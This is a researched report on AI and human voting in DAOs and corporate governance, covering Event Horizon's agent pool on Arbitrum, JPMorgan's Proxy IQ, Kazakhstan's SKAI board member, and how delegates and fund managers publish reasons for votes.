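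SEEDGov, another delegate in L2BEAT's thread, noted that the pool now had 187 active agents, whereas only 18 people had voted in December, and asked who controlled the agents. The DAO could not tell from the agents' published reasons, because if one person ran twenty agents, each could still give a sincere and well-argued rationale. To find the duplication, the DAO would need evidence about the users.

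Brook objected to the lack of transparency about how the agents made decisions. This objection came closest to relying on the agents' reasoning, but it was about missing information and did not cite a particular rationale.

Event Horizon backed L2BEAT's proposal and left the amount to the delegates. Its own members and agents then cast 189 votes for cutting the pool to 100,000 ARB, 25 for no change and 3 for closure, with 1 abstention. The agents thus helped support a cut of nearly 99% in their own voting power. They may have followed their users' preferences, but they may also have been influenced by Event Horizon's endorsement, which was part of the forum discussion it had begun giving them to read. Rerunning the agents' votes without the endorsement could have helped separate the two influences.

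The Arbitrum vote closed on 5 June 2025. According to an update in L2BEAT's thread, Option B received the most support, more than 3% of votable tokens took part, and the MSS began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

### The year that did not end on time

Event Horizon's one-year term should have ended in September 2025, but the Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* still listed it among the active initiatives for September to December. The Foundation recorded the same 100,000 ARB in place on 31 March 2026 and did not report that the DAO's tokens had returned to the treasury until the following quarter. These records contradict the commentary on AI in governance, which treats the one-year term as a success because the community had to make a conscious choice when the year ended and declined to renew.

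The pool also kept voting. Goverland's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2025), a page on an app that tracks DAO votes, records 378 votes in the pool on a new quorum rule that delegates proposed in October 2025. No renewal vote is known. In practice, the loan continued because nobody stopped it. Event Horizon had wanted roughly this arrangement, and 404 DAO and krst had argued against it.

An expiry date only takes effect if someone enforces it or a smart contract returns the tokens automatically. The DAO had considered a contract with a recall function before choosing a group to hold the tokens. That group was closing down in 2025, and its duties passed to the Foundation. The delay did little harm because the June vote had already reduced the loan to 100,000 ARB. If the pool had still held 7 million ARB, the delay would have left a top-20 delegate voting for more than six months beyond its term.

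### Why the DAO could act

The DAO could act in June because it still owned the tokens and could recall them with an ordinary Snapshot vote. Delegates could justify doing so by comparing the written mandate, which promised to bring in human voters, with the pool of AI agents. They did not need to understand how any agent worked. The turnout figures strengthened the case, although Event Horizon supplied most of them and the DAO had never agreed what number would count as failure. Even if the pool had met its target with agents, it would have faced the objection that nobody had approved them.

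The process still depended on L2BEAT, which had followed the project for months and was willing to write the proposal. Without L2BEAT, the DAO might have waited for the expiry date. One delegate who voted to close the pool wrote that it should not have fallen to L2BEAT to hold Event Horizon accountable. It also helped that Event Horizon agreed to the cut, since an operator that wanted to keep its 7 million votes could have voted them against the proposal.

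The agents' rationales had almost no effect on the outcome, partly because the delegates who could recall the pool's tokens saw only summaries. A user could read her own agent's reasons and correct its next vote, but she had not lent the tokens and could not recall them. Full publication would have let the delegates check for copied reasons or votes that contradicted a user's instructions. It would not have settled the main complaint, because an agent can explain every vote faithfully while doing a job its principals never gave it.

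## AI in corporate votes: JPMorgan's Proxy IQ and Kazakhstan's SKAI

Anyone could look up how Event Horizon's pool had voted on Arbitrum, though its agents' reasons were harder to see. Companies disclose less about their votes. A fund manager in the United States may publish its votes months after casting them, and a board may never reveal how its directors voted. JPMorgan and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund have both brought AI into such votes.

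### Voting with other people's shares

Shareholders of a listed company vote on its directors, executive pay, and proposals from other shareholders. Few attend shareholder meetings, so most vote by proxy, authorizing somebody else to cast their vote. People who save through a fund usually leave the decision to the fund's manager, who may hold shares in thousands of companies. Proxy advisers sell these managers research, voting recommendations and software for casting votes. Two advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, together held around 97% of the market by 2024, according to the news site Banking Dive.

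The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American fund managers, helped this business grow. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a January 2026 speech, the director of the SEC's investment management division admitted that past SEC actions may have led managers to treat paying for voting advice as protection against the regulator. Many managers made an adviser's recommendation their default vote. They could override it, but the director said that overriding any default takes a lot of effort.

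### Proxy IQ

JPMorgan's asset management arm looks after more than $7 trillion for clients. In January 2026, news outlets reported on a memo telling clients that the division would stop using proxy advisers for votes at US companies and use an internal AI tool, Proxy IQ, instead. Banking Dive reported that the tool would combine and analyse proprietary data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, and that JPMorgan would complete the change in the first quarter.

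Portfolio managers appear to keep the final decision. Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes a Wall Street Journal article on the memo that describes the AI as giving them recommendations. There is no public record of how often they reject one. If each of the 3,000 meetings had ten items, the tool would produce 30,000 recommendations, and spending two minutes on each would take 1,000 hours. People probably study the contested votes and accept the tool's recommendation on most of the others. If so, the director's remark about defaults applies to Proxy IQ as much as to ISS.

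In *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, Richard Torrenzano (2026), who runs a communications firm, suspects that one gatekeeper has replaced another and argues that JPMorgan now controls the machinery it used to criticize. This has a practical drawback for companies. They can study ISS's policies before a meeting and prepare an answer, but the reported parts of JPMorgan's memo do not mention showing Proxy IQ's analysis to companies or clients.

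The 2026 voting season left it unclear how much difference the tool made. In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026), who work for Teneo, a firm that advises companies, examined S&P 500 meetings in the first half of the year, after JPMorgan and Wells Fargo had adopted AI tools. They reasoned that if ISS had lost influence, the gap in investor support between proposals it backed and those it opposed would have narrowed. The gap widened from 26 to 28 percentage points on executive pay. It narrowed slightly for directors, from 13.3 to 12.6 points, and much more for shareholder proposals on governance, from 35 to 23.

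Carter and colleagues concluded that ISS's influence had not waned. However, this gap is weak evidence of influence, because ISS and investors may object to the same pay package independently. A change in one firm's votes would also be hard to detect in an average across all investors, so finding out whether Proxy IQ changed anything would require examining JPMorgan's own votes.

### What Form N-PX reveals

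Those votes are public. According to the SEC's *Enhanced Reporting of Proxy Votes by Registered Management Investment Companies*, American funds have had to report their voting records every year since the agency adopted Form N-PX in 2003. Each report covers July to June and is due by 31 August, according to the law firm Troutman (2021), so JPMorgan's 2026 reports should include the first season with Proxy IQ.

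A comparison with 2025 would need some care because JPMorgan had already planned to remove outside recommendations from its voting systems by the end of 2024 and rely on its own staff. Any change in its votes might show how Proxy IQ differs from those staff, but would be weak evidence of how Proxy IQ differs from ISS.

The SEC expanded the form in 2022. The additions include the number of shares voted, the number on loan that the fund did not recall, and a standard category for each matter, according to the law firm Goodwin (2022). Large investment managers must also report their votes on executive pay (Seward & Kissel, 2022). But managers do not have to give a reason for any vote or disclose that an AI system recommended it.

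This fits the form's purpose. In April 2026, the SEC invited comments on its plan to seek an extension for the form. In its notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2026), the SEC explained that the form helps investors "evaluate overall patterns in the manager's voting behavior". If a fund supported an independent chair at one bank and opposed one at a similar bank, the form would reveal the inconsistency. But a client could not tell from it whether Proxy IQ had misread a filing or a portfolio manager had overruled the tool because she trusted the second bank's chair.

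Other rules on corporate voting changed in 2026 or may change soon. In September the SEC proposed to drop its rule on shareholder proposals and leave the subject to state law and companies' own documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). On 2 December it published its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which confirms that managers of index funds and other passive strategies can agree with clients not to vote, or only to abstain. Managers can also vote in the same proportions as other shareholders (mirror voting) or let the fund's investors decide.

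None of these changes would make managers give reasons, but they could reduce the number of votes that need a reason. A mirror vote can at least be explained simply and accurately, because the manager copied how other shareholders voted.

The December guidance also repeats that a manager who votes for clients should investigate enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, a duty that matters for AI tools. The next day, SEC chair Paul Atkins added that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisers, as reported in EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). A manager presumably has no less responsibility when it uses a tool it built itself. If Proxy IQ misread a pay table, JPMorgan would be responsible for the vote, although a client might never learn of the error.

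### Reasons for internal review

A manager can keep detailed reasons without publishing them. Proxywise, a young company, sells AI for shareholder voting that is designed to do this. *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, by Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos, describes the product. The three are Proxywise's two founders and an adviser, so they have an interest in selling it.

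The system converts a client's written voting policy into rules. For each item on a ballot, it gathers evidence from the company's filings, then recommends a vote and supports the main facts with word-for-word quotations. If the policy is ambiguous or the evidence is insufficient, it sends the item to a person with a list of points to consider. When someone confirms or overrides a recommendation, the system records their reason.

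Suppose the voting policy is to vote against directors who sit on more than four boards. The system quotes a sentence from the filing that lists five boards for one director and recommends a vote against. An analyst knows that the director is about to leave one of the boards, votes in favour and records why. A reviewer can check the quotation in seconds and see that a person made the final decision, but she still has to trust that the analyst's stated reason was the real one. The form filed with the SEC would show only a vote for the director.

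Two investors tested Proxywise alongside their usual processes in 2026. Koster and colleagues found that its recommendations could favour shareholder proposals more than an investor's past votes would suggest. They attribute this to broadly worded policies and correct it by adding examples and recording overrides as precedents.

Another explanation is that the manager's policy may promise support for proposals that its staff usually vote against. In that case, the system applied the policy correctly, and the correction taught it to depart from the policy as the staff do. Clients who chose the manager because of its policy would want to know this, but only the internal reviewers would have seen the discrepancy.

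### SKAI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The Government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. On 26 September 2025, an AI system named SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights".

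SKAI is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. Its developers gave SKAI the board's decisions since 2008, internal and external regulations, and other documents from the fund's history. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio. The fund promised that SKAI would make its governance more transparent.

SKAI's first meeting covered the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), says SKAI presented figures showing that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge. The number of contracts had risen from 414 to 7,227, while the number of producers had fallen from 516 to 497. Either the method of counting had changed or one of the figures was wrong, and a sceptical director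 might have asked which. The account says SKAI can produce reasoned recommendations and decisions on every agenda item, but does not mention any that it produced.

The fund's annual report for 2025 contains more about SKAI's attendance than about its votes. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records SKAI at six of the seven meetings held during its membership. It sat on no committee. The fund describes AI's part in the board's work as processing information, analysing data and preparing recommendations, which is closer to an adviser's job than a director's. The board met in person only five times that year and held its other 16 meetings by absentee vote, in which members submit ballots, so at least one of SKAI's six meetings must have been an absentee vote.

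A separate sustainability report lists SKAI as one of eight board members. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human, and SKAI simply as a member. According to a footnote, no other board in Central Asia had included an AI system before, and SKAI's data never leaves the fund's premises. The footnote does not mention voting rights. The fund has not explained why SKAI is no longer called independent. An Al Jazeera article, republished by Dominican Republic Post as *Inside Kazakhstan’s push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), still described SKAI as having voting rights a year after its election.

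None of SKAI's votes, or reasons for them, appear to have been published. The fund's reports do not give the human directors' individual votes either. SKAI's vote could matter because the board decides by simple majority. If the seven human members split four to three, SKAI could vote with the minority and produce a tie.

### Can an AI system be a director?

Kazakh law seems to bar SKAI from serving on Samruk-Kazyna's board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes the law on joint-stock companies, under which "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person". When an association of minority shareholders questioned the appointment, the fund replied that under its own special law, the Government elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the firm Unicase, points out that the Government's power to choose directors does not change who is eligible.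 His reading looks stronger, since the general law still applies on points the special one does not cover.

Directors are not allowed to delegate their duties, yet in absentee votes someone has to load SKAI's documents, arrange its participation and presumably sign its ballot. A court could view that person as the one who voted. It is also unclear whether SKAI's ballot counts towards a quorum.

These doubts affect outsiders because the board approves bond issues and sales of large stakes in companies. If a court cancelled such a decision, investors on the other side of the deal could lose money, so Ospanov advises them to ask for written promises of compensation. The risk may be small. Shareholders can legally challenge a board decision, but the fund's only shareholder is the Government that appointed SKAI. A director who was absent or voted against the decision can also sue, but would have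 to challenge a board chaired by the prime minister.

Liability is harder to assign. A human director who approves a ruinous deal can lose her reputation and perhaps face a lawsuit. The Government could remove SKAI, but nobody could sue it because it has no legal personality. The fund also requires directors to declare conflicts of interest and abstain from voting when they have one. It is unclear who would declare a conflict for SKAI, or make it abstain, if the board discussed Kazakhtelecom, which owns the computers SKAI runs on.

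In December 2026 Kazakhstan's president ordered a review of the performance of the Samruk-Kazyna fund's leadership by 31 March 2027, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*. The order emphasizes AI adoption, but it is unclear whether anyone will examine what SKAI has contributed to the board.

### What publication would add

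Proxy IQ's reasons would be most useful to people who could act on them. A company that saw the analysis before its meeting could point out errors, such as a mix-up between this year's pay and last year's. A pension fund could compare the reasons with the instructions it gave JPMorgan, and move its money if they conflicted. An individual saver would gain less, unless a journalist or researcher read thousands of reasons for her. Some fund managers already publish reasons voluntarily, and researchers have studied the effects.

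SKAI's votes would have to be published first. Kazakhstan's citizens have an interest in the fund because it manages state property, but they cannot appoint or dismiss its directors. The Government can, and the head of the Government chairs the board. In Bovens's terms, the forum that should question the board overlaps with it. Publishing the votes would at least let journalists and members of parliament ask why SKAI had opposed a sale, or why it had never opposed a proposal.

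The case for confidentiality is strong for some decisions. If SKAI supported selling a company at any price above a certain sum, bidders would learn from its published reason how little they could offer. Fund managers talk privately with the companies they invest in, and an analyst explaining an override might mention a chief executive's plan to retire. Companies could also study published reasons to learn which phrases in a filing win a favourable recommendation. Proxywise promises to keep its clients' internal voting guidelines confidential, and detailed reasons could reveal much of those guidelines.

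Analysts may also be more candid when their reasons are confidential. An analyst can write that the policy is badly drafted if she expects only colleagues to read her note, but she will probably write something safer if she expects the company's lawyers to read it. Internal reviewers can also test a reason, because they have the system's inputs and can rerun the system with one fact changed. A client who reads only the published text can judge little more than whether the reason is plausible.

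But internal reviewers work for the firm whose votes they are checking, and may not look hard for a pattern that would embarrass it. An outside auditor could check the same records without making them public. Publishing reasons later would solve some of the other problems. Form N-PX already appears after the meetings, so reasons published with it could not disrupt a vote, and Samruk-Kazyna could release SKAI's view of a sale once the buyer had paid. The fund could also publish how often SKAI voted, abstained or disagreed with the majority without revealing any prices.

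## Human delegates on Arbitrum and Cardano who are asked for reasons

Arbitrum's DAO and the Cardano blockchain both encourage human delegates to explain their votes. Arbitrum has paid for rationales under several versions of an incentive programme. Cardano lets every voter attach one to a vote and relies mostly on delegates' concern for their reputation. Writing a rationale takes a person time, whereas a voting agent can produce one with almost no effort, so these two networks provide evidence of how much people will explain their votes in return for money or reputation.

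### How Arbitrum paid for rationales

Publishing rationales made up 25% of each delegate's score in Arbitrum's first incentive programme. In September 2024 the administrators proposed a renewal, which chvax.eth posted as *[ARBITRUM] [Non-Constitutional] Arbitrum DAO Delegate Incentive Program*. The DAO adopted version 1.5, which cut the share for rationales to 10% and doubled the share for feedback on proposals to 30%. Delegates could earn up to $7,000 a month. The top pay tier began at a score of 85%, so a delegate with full marks elsewhere could reach it without publishing any rationales.

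In February 2025, version 1.6 merged the separate score for rationales into the score for feedback. *Introducing v1.6* (2025) treated their practical value as limited. Version 1.7, introduced in August, cut pay by about 40% and raised the minimum voting power from 50,000 to 500,000 ARB, according to the *DIP v1.7 Final Report*. The report puts payments for May to October 2025 at $402,080, or about $2,611 per delegate per month.

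The Arbitrum Foundation then proposed version 2.0, in which existing members would vouch for new ones before anyone could be paid, but the proposal failed. After reviewing the feedback from that vote, the Foundation dropped the vouching, put delegates and other contributors into separate proposals, and added concrete budgets. It thus acted on voters' reasons, though as a proposer who wanted the next vote to go better rather than as a token holder checking on a delegate.

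Version 2.1 made that use of rationales an explicit goal. The Foundation's *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* offered to pay delegates with at least 200,000 ARB of voting power for each vote if they posted a rationale within five days of the vote closing. They would share between $5,000 and $15,000 per proposal in proportion to their voting power, each capped at $300 to $700. If a proposal failed, its author could read the rationales to learn why. The programme excluded platforms for AI agents, so Event Horizon's pool could not have joined.

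Voting ran from 4 to 11 December 2025. The proposal passed with 124.54 million ARB in favour, 34.16 million against and 73.68 million abstaining, according to Frisson's *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*.

### What the payments bought

The Arbitrum OpCo, an organization that runs programmes for the DAO, took over RAD and reviewed it after the March 2026 votes. *RAD Update #3* (Arbitrum OpCo, 2026) reports that a missing rationale was the main reason delegates went unpaid. Nobody checked the quality of rationales, so a delegate could meet the requirement by writing that she had voted for a proposal because she liked it. OpCo concluded that the rule had become "a pointless matter of bureaucracy" and suggested cutting pay by 10% for a missing rationale instead of withholding all of it.

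Most delegates who replied agreed. One preferred to keep the rule, arguing that even an insubstantial rationale nudges people to read a proposal before they vote. Arbitrum OpCo's *RAD Eligibility Requirements Update* (2026) applied the smaller penalty to votes starting in May. The monthly results, including those in *Rewarding Active Delegates* (2026), allow a rough comparison:

| Month in 2026 | Penalty for a missing or late rationale | Votes by enrolled delegates | Votes with an on-time rationale |
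|---|---|---|---|
| April | All pay for that vote | 88 | 60 (68%) |
| May | 10% of pay | 109 | 53 (49%) |
| June | 10% of pay | 123 | 82 (67%) |
| July | 10% of pay | 117 | 70 (60%) |
| August | 10% of pay | 78 | 48 (62%) |

May included an election for Arbitrum's Security Council, in which only 11 of 31 voters posted a rationale on time. Without that election, May's rate would have been 54%. By June the rate was almost back to April's level. Cutting the penalty by 90% therefore seems to have had a modest effect, though the proposals differed from month to month, and some delegates had voted too rarely to be paid regardless of what they wrote.

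The delegate Paulo Fonseca had predicted something like this before the December vote, arguing that delegates publish reasons to build a record that attracts more voting power, and that most of the respected ones kept doing so after version 1.6 stopped rewarding it. The August figures fit that account. Six delegates voted on all three proposals and posted no rationale on time for any of them. One of them, Camelot, received $1,350 instead of the $1,500 maximum. Lampros DAO, with much less voting power, gave up about $8.

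The number of delegates who missed payments under the strict rule is more surprising, since one sentence would have earned them the money. In April, 19 delegates voted on every proposal and only 14 received any payment. A voting agent would have collected the full amount each time. A person's missing rationale is weak evidence of how much attention she gave the vote, but an agent's complete record of rationales would show only that its operator had turned the feature on.

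RAD cost less than its predecessor, though there were also fewer proposals to vote on. Arbitrum OpCo's *RAD Bi-annual Transparency Report* (2026) shows rewards of $144,500 for November 2025 to May 2026, an average of about $20,600 a month, compared with $67,000 a month under versions 1.6 and 1.7.

### Short reasons and empty ones

Entropy, a firm that manages programmes for the DAO, voted against RAD and gave its reasons in the thread *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program*. It expected the requirement for rationales to revive old quarrels over delegate pay. It also doubted that the DAO needed to spend about $30,000 a month to buy votes, since large holders had recently delegated more tokens and a change to the quorum was coming. Entropy suggested trying several months without rewards. A supporter could check the cost and the new delegations and dispute the forecast. One replied, in effect,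 that delegates might have kept voting only because they hoped to be paid later.

By comparison, an entry from 12 December 2025 in dzack23's *DZack23.eth Delegate Communications thread* (2025) records "(Tentatively) voting Abstain" on the quorum change. The entry shows how the delegate was leaning, but a token holder would have to look elsewhere for any reason.

Length is a poor guide to a rationale's quality, though. In *Arbitrum Triple Dip (Delegate Incentive Program)*, paulofonseca (2025) announced an abstention on another proposal "because I wrote this proposal". That reason is complete and anyone can confirm it at the top of the page, so a 200-word minimum would have made the rationale worse.

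Some delegates had also met deadlines without giving a reason. They posted that they had voted in favour and would explain later, then edited the post weeks afterwards. RAD's manager therefore checked the forum's edit history and dated each rationale from when its content first appeared.

### The quarrel over AI-written rationales

Fonseca's main objection to RAD was that paying for rationales would fill the forum with "slop AI vote rationales". If the programme accepted any text, delegates would submit AI-generated text, and if it judged quality, the DAO would again have to pay people to grade comments. Fonseca recalled that the results had taken three weeks under version 1.5, and thought it better to pay for the vote alone.

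Other delegates thought the danger was overstated, because readers would notice generated text and its author's reputation would suffer. One participant proposed asking, in doubtful cases, "does it actually represent the delegates view?" Fonseca asked how anyone could tell. Another delegate hoped people used AI to work through long proposals before voting, not to justify their votes afterwards, but admitted this was hard to verify. The Foundation replied that OpCo could write rules if abuse appeared.

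The proposed test is whether a delegate's published reasons are faithful, meaning that they led to her vote, and nobody can tell this from the text alone. Whether she had the reasons before she decided matters more than who wrote them. Suppose she votes for a grant because she likes the team, then asks a chatbot for three good arguments. She may agree with all three and post them in good conscience, but they had no part in her vote. The same would be true if she had invented the arguments herself, and RAD gave her five days after the vote closed to do so.

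By the spring OpCo was complaining about missing rationales and one-line ones. The feared flood of machine-written essays did not feature in its review.

### How Cardano ties a rationale to a vote

Cardano calls its delegates delegated representatives, or DReps. When a DRep votes, the transaction can include a link to a document and the document's hash. *How to write a Cardano DRep vote rationale*, a guide on the voting and discussion site DRepTalk, explains how to publish reasons this way. The DRep writes her reasons, usually in a single comment field. The site saves them in the format of CIP-100, a community standard for governance documents, and computes the hash. Her wallet then submits the vote with the link and hash. Anyone can later check the document against the hash, as with Cybergov's records.

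A delegate therefore cannot rewrite her reasons unnoticed, the way she could on a forum. She can replace them by voting again while voting is open, but the replacement is also recorded. The file containing her reasons can still disappear if its host shuts down and nobody has kept a copy.

Cardano's hash protects less than Cybergov's manifest did. It covers only the finished text, while Cybergov hashed what its models had read as well as what they wrote. Cardano's hash links the text to the account that voted, but it doesn't show whether the delegate, an assistant or a chatbot wrote it.

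DRepTalk advises delegates to write a rationale but notes that they don't have to. The constitutional committee, a small body that judges whether proposals comply with Cardano's constitution, has a stricter duty. Under the constitution ratified in February 2025, a member who found a proposal unconstitutional had to cite the provisions it violated. This is useful because readers can look up the provisions and argue about them. A separate standard, CIP-136, gives committee members a longer template with space for precedents, counterarguments and, if the member is an organization, its internal vote. The blockchain record takes the same form for both groups. Dune's *gov action vote*, a guide to a database of Cardano votes, lists one pair of fields for the link and hash, whatever the voter's role.

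Coverage statistics count a vote as having a rationale if it has a link attached, according to DRepTalk's *Reading a DRep's governance record*. Nobody checks whether the file opens or whether the reasoning holds up, so a link to a blank page would raise a delegate's coverage. A delegate who explains every vote on a podcast but attaches no links would score zero.

Some delegates do far more than the rules require. RCADA publishes a full rationale for each of its votes on a public page. Of its 42 votes by June 2026, 22 were in favour, 2 were against and 18 were abstentions. A holder could learn things from the full list that no single rationale would show, for example that RCADA almost never votes against anything.

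### Do token holders respond?

There is very little evidence on whether publishing reasons makes human delegates more accountable. Arbitrum's monthly reports and Cardano's coverage statistics count the rationales that delegates publish, but they don't count readers or link rationales to later changes in delegation.

The most relevant remarks come from a February 2026 workshop run by Beyond MVG (2026), a project that studies Cardano's governance. The nine listed attendees discussed why holders switch delegates. The workshop's summary lists how delegates vote, news and events, popularity contests, and wallets that make delegation awkward, but not rationales. When the group discussed why delegates leave rationales out, the reasons included fear of losing delegation and hostile reactions on social media, along with conflicts of interest among delegates who apply for treasury money themselves.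 So some delegates apparently believe that holders, or at least hostile people on social media, will read their rationales.

If many delegates fear annoying their supporters, voluntary rationales will be a biased sample, because delegates will publish popular reasons and withhold unpopular ones. Holders would then be least likely to see the reasons they most need to know. Arbitrum's payments do little to correct this, since a delegate can hide an awkward reason by writing that she liked the proposal.

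One delegate on Arbitrum claimed to rely on other people's rationales when judging those people's votes. This is only one person's account, and it comes from a delegate rather than a token holder.

DRepTalk already charts each delegate's voting power over about 80 days, so a researcher could look for changes after a controversial rationale. But it would be hard to tell whether holders were reacting to the rationale or to the vote. A holder who leaves after her delegate supports an expensive project may object to the project, however well the delegate explained the vote. It would be better to compare delegates who voted the same way on the same proposal, some with a rationale and some without.

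DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Analytics* found that six delegates cast half of the voting power used on a typical recent Cardano decision. A journalist could therefore cover half the vote by reading only six rationales, if all six delegates had written one.

### Can payment make delegates vote honestly?

Arbitrum's payments got delegates to vote and write some text. In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026), Beccuti and Schneider, who both work at the Cardano Foundation, use a mathematical model to examine whether payment can also get voters to judge honestly.

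In the model, a proposal is either good or bad, and everyone starts with the same belief, called the prior, about which is more likely. Each delegate chooses how much effort to spend on research. More effort costs more, but it brings a more accurate private signal about the proposal and attracts more voting power. Delegates care only about their pay and the cost of their effort. A delegate votes sincerely if, after seeing her signal, she supports the side she thinks is more likely to be right. Nobody ever learns for certain whether the proposal was good, so pay can depend only on the effort levels, which the distribution of voting power reveals, and on which delegates were on the winning side.

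Their first theorem is that when the prior favours one side, no payment rule can make sincere voting earn strictly more than the alternative at every positive level of effort.

Suppose, for example, that five delegates start out 70% confident that a proposal is good. Four of them do little research, and their signals are right 60% of the time. A bad signal lowers their confidence only to about 61%, so they vote in favour whatever they find. The fifth does more research and gets a signal that is right 80% of the time. If it is bad, her confidence falls to about 37%, and she should vote against.

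The other four votes are fixed, so her pay depends only on her own vote. For her to strictly prefer voting in favour after a good signal, a vote in favour must earn her more in expectation than a vote against. For her to strictly prefer voting against after a bad signal, it must earn her less, so the payments can't do both. The payer can set the two expected amounts equal, which removes any reason to lie but leaves no financial reason to be honest.

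RAD roughly did this by paying delegates according to their voting power, whichever way they voted. Adding a payment for a rationale doesn't change the fifth delegate's calculation if she earns the same for explaining either vote. The payment may still help if writing a rationale makes her do the research, as the delegate who defended the five-day rule believed. That effect probably disappears if she writes only one line or has a chatbot write it.

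Beccuti and Schneider model votes but not written reasons, which can include facts that the payer can check. If the fifth delegate found that the budget counts the same salary twice and wrote that down, the payer could confirm it and reward her for it, whichever side won. Someone has to check the reasons, though. Arbitrum's version 1.5 employed people to assess feedback, with an administrative budget of about $192,000 a year, and the DAO moved away from it partly because delegates disliked subjective scores.

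The theorem does not rule out rules that work at particular levels of effort. Beccuti and Schneider propose paying only the delegates on the winning side, in proportion to their voting power, and only if that side contains a majority of the delegates by headcount. The headcount condition stops one delegate with 60% of the voting power from winning alone and taking the whole budget. If all delegates put in the same positive effort and the others vote sincerely, each does best by voting sincerely too, because other informed people are more likely to choose the side she believes in.

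With three delegates, a budget of 1.2, a unit cost of effort of 1 and an even prior, the rule can raise the chance of a correct decision from 86.2%, when everyone is paid in proportion to effort, to 91.2%. However, each delegate's pay after costs falls from about 0.133 to 0.083 because the delegates work harder for the same budget. The rule also permits the old level of effort, and all three would be better off keeping to it.

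It also permits worse outcomes. If delegates all expect the others to approve a proposal regardless of the evidence, each does best by approving it too, because a lone dissenter gets nothing. When delegates put in unequal effort, voting sincerely may not be a delegate's best choice even if the others do so. A fixed budget spread over a large group also buys little research from each member. Under the proportional rule, with the same budget, 101 delegates would each have a signal that was right only about 51% of the time, and their majority would be right about 59% of the time.

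The conditional rule would pay nothing for dissent if it were applied to rationales. On an ordinary proposal, a delegate in Entropy's position would lose the vote and go unpaid, even if her objections were the most useful text in the thread. The rule also works badly if delegates can see and copy one another's votes, so Beccuti and Schneider suggest studying votes that stay hidden until the deadline. Rationales would have to stay hidden too, since a reason reveals the vote. Fonseca, by contrast, wanted to reward large delegates for commenting before voting began, while the author could still change the proposal.

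## Fund managers who publish reasons for shareholder votes

In the United States, Form N-PX requires fund managers to report only their votes, and managers are not paid for each reason they publish. Some publish reasons anyway, and have done so for long enough that researchers can compare hundreds of thousands of them with the managers' voting records and with what companies did afterwards.

*Transparency in Voting* (Macciocchi, Michaely and colleagues, 2026) covers 33.6 million votes that 1,675 institutional investors, such as fund managers, pension funds and banks, cast at US companies between July 2013 and June 2023. The data firm Diligent collected the reasons from investors' websites and reports, and from the companies that process their votes. Only 4% of the votes came with a reason, and about 18% of the investors ever gave one. But investors that explained at least one vote in a season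 explained 74% of their votes against management at annual meetings, compared with 12% of their votes with management.

Many of the published reasons contain little information. Macciocchi and colleagues read every reason that appeared at least 500 times or had only one or two words, and marked the uninformative ones as boilerplate. Investors gave a reason for 7.5% of the votes that supported directors and fitted the investor's usual pattern, but gave one that was not boilerplate for only 2.2%. The most common reason was "A vote for the director nominees is warranted". LGT Capital Partners' *Proxy Voting Report Direct Equity Investments 2026* (2026) still prints almost the same sentence beside one Accenture director after another.

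Short or repeated reasons can still be informative. For example, "Overly prescriptive" counted as a real objection to a shareholder proposal. LPPI's *2026 Q2 Shareholder Voting Report* (2026) also uses standard wording, but its explanation for opposing directors of the Hong Kong company PCCW includes a code for the policy guideline on board diversity. A reader can look up the guideline and count the women on the board.

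### Who explains votes, and to whom

Macciocchi and colleagues argue that investors write their reasons for votes for three audiences. Companies can learn what to fix, and clients can see that the manager is paying attention. The third audience is regulators, other investors and bodies whose principles the investor has signed. European Union rules, for example, require asset managers to explain their most significant votes.

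To test this, the researchers linked each audience to investor characteristics. In an average season, about 10% of investors explained at least one vote. The estimates below show how much each characteristic changed an investor's chance of doing so.

| Audience | Characteristic of the investor | Change in the chance of explaining any vote |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Follows ISS at least 99% of the time | −3.4 percentage points |
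| Companies | Follows management at least 99% of the time | −4.5 points |
| Clients | Pension fund (compared with banks, unions and others) | +11.8 points |
| Clients | Fund manager (same comparison) | +4.9 points |
| Regulators and peers | Signed the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment | +12.1 points |
| Regulators and peers | Home country has a code for responsible shareholders | +6.1 points |

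The estimates fit the theory, but they don't separate the audiences well. Macciocchi and colleagues acknowledge that an investor may sign the UN-backed principles because its clients care about them. They also sent a survey to 202 professionals who work on shareholder voting and received 22 replies. The motive with the strongest support was showing others in the industry that the investor takes its duties seriously. Of 19 respondents, 14 said that clients focused on environmental and social issues were among the most likely to want reasons, and only one named individual savers.

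Whether an investor gives reasons for its votes is mostly a matter of standing policy. The investor's identity accounted for about 41% of the variation in whether a vote came with a reason, and the proposal accounted for about 2%. Of the investors that explained none of their votes in one season, 98% explained none in the next.

Within that policy, investors choose which votes to explain. They were 56 percentage points more likely to give a reason when they voted against management. They were also 26 points more likely to explain a vote at a company with which they did business, perhaps because outsiders might otherwise suspect a conflict of interest. Where such business ties exist, clients have more cause than usual to wonder whether the published reason is the real one.

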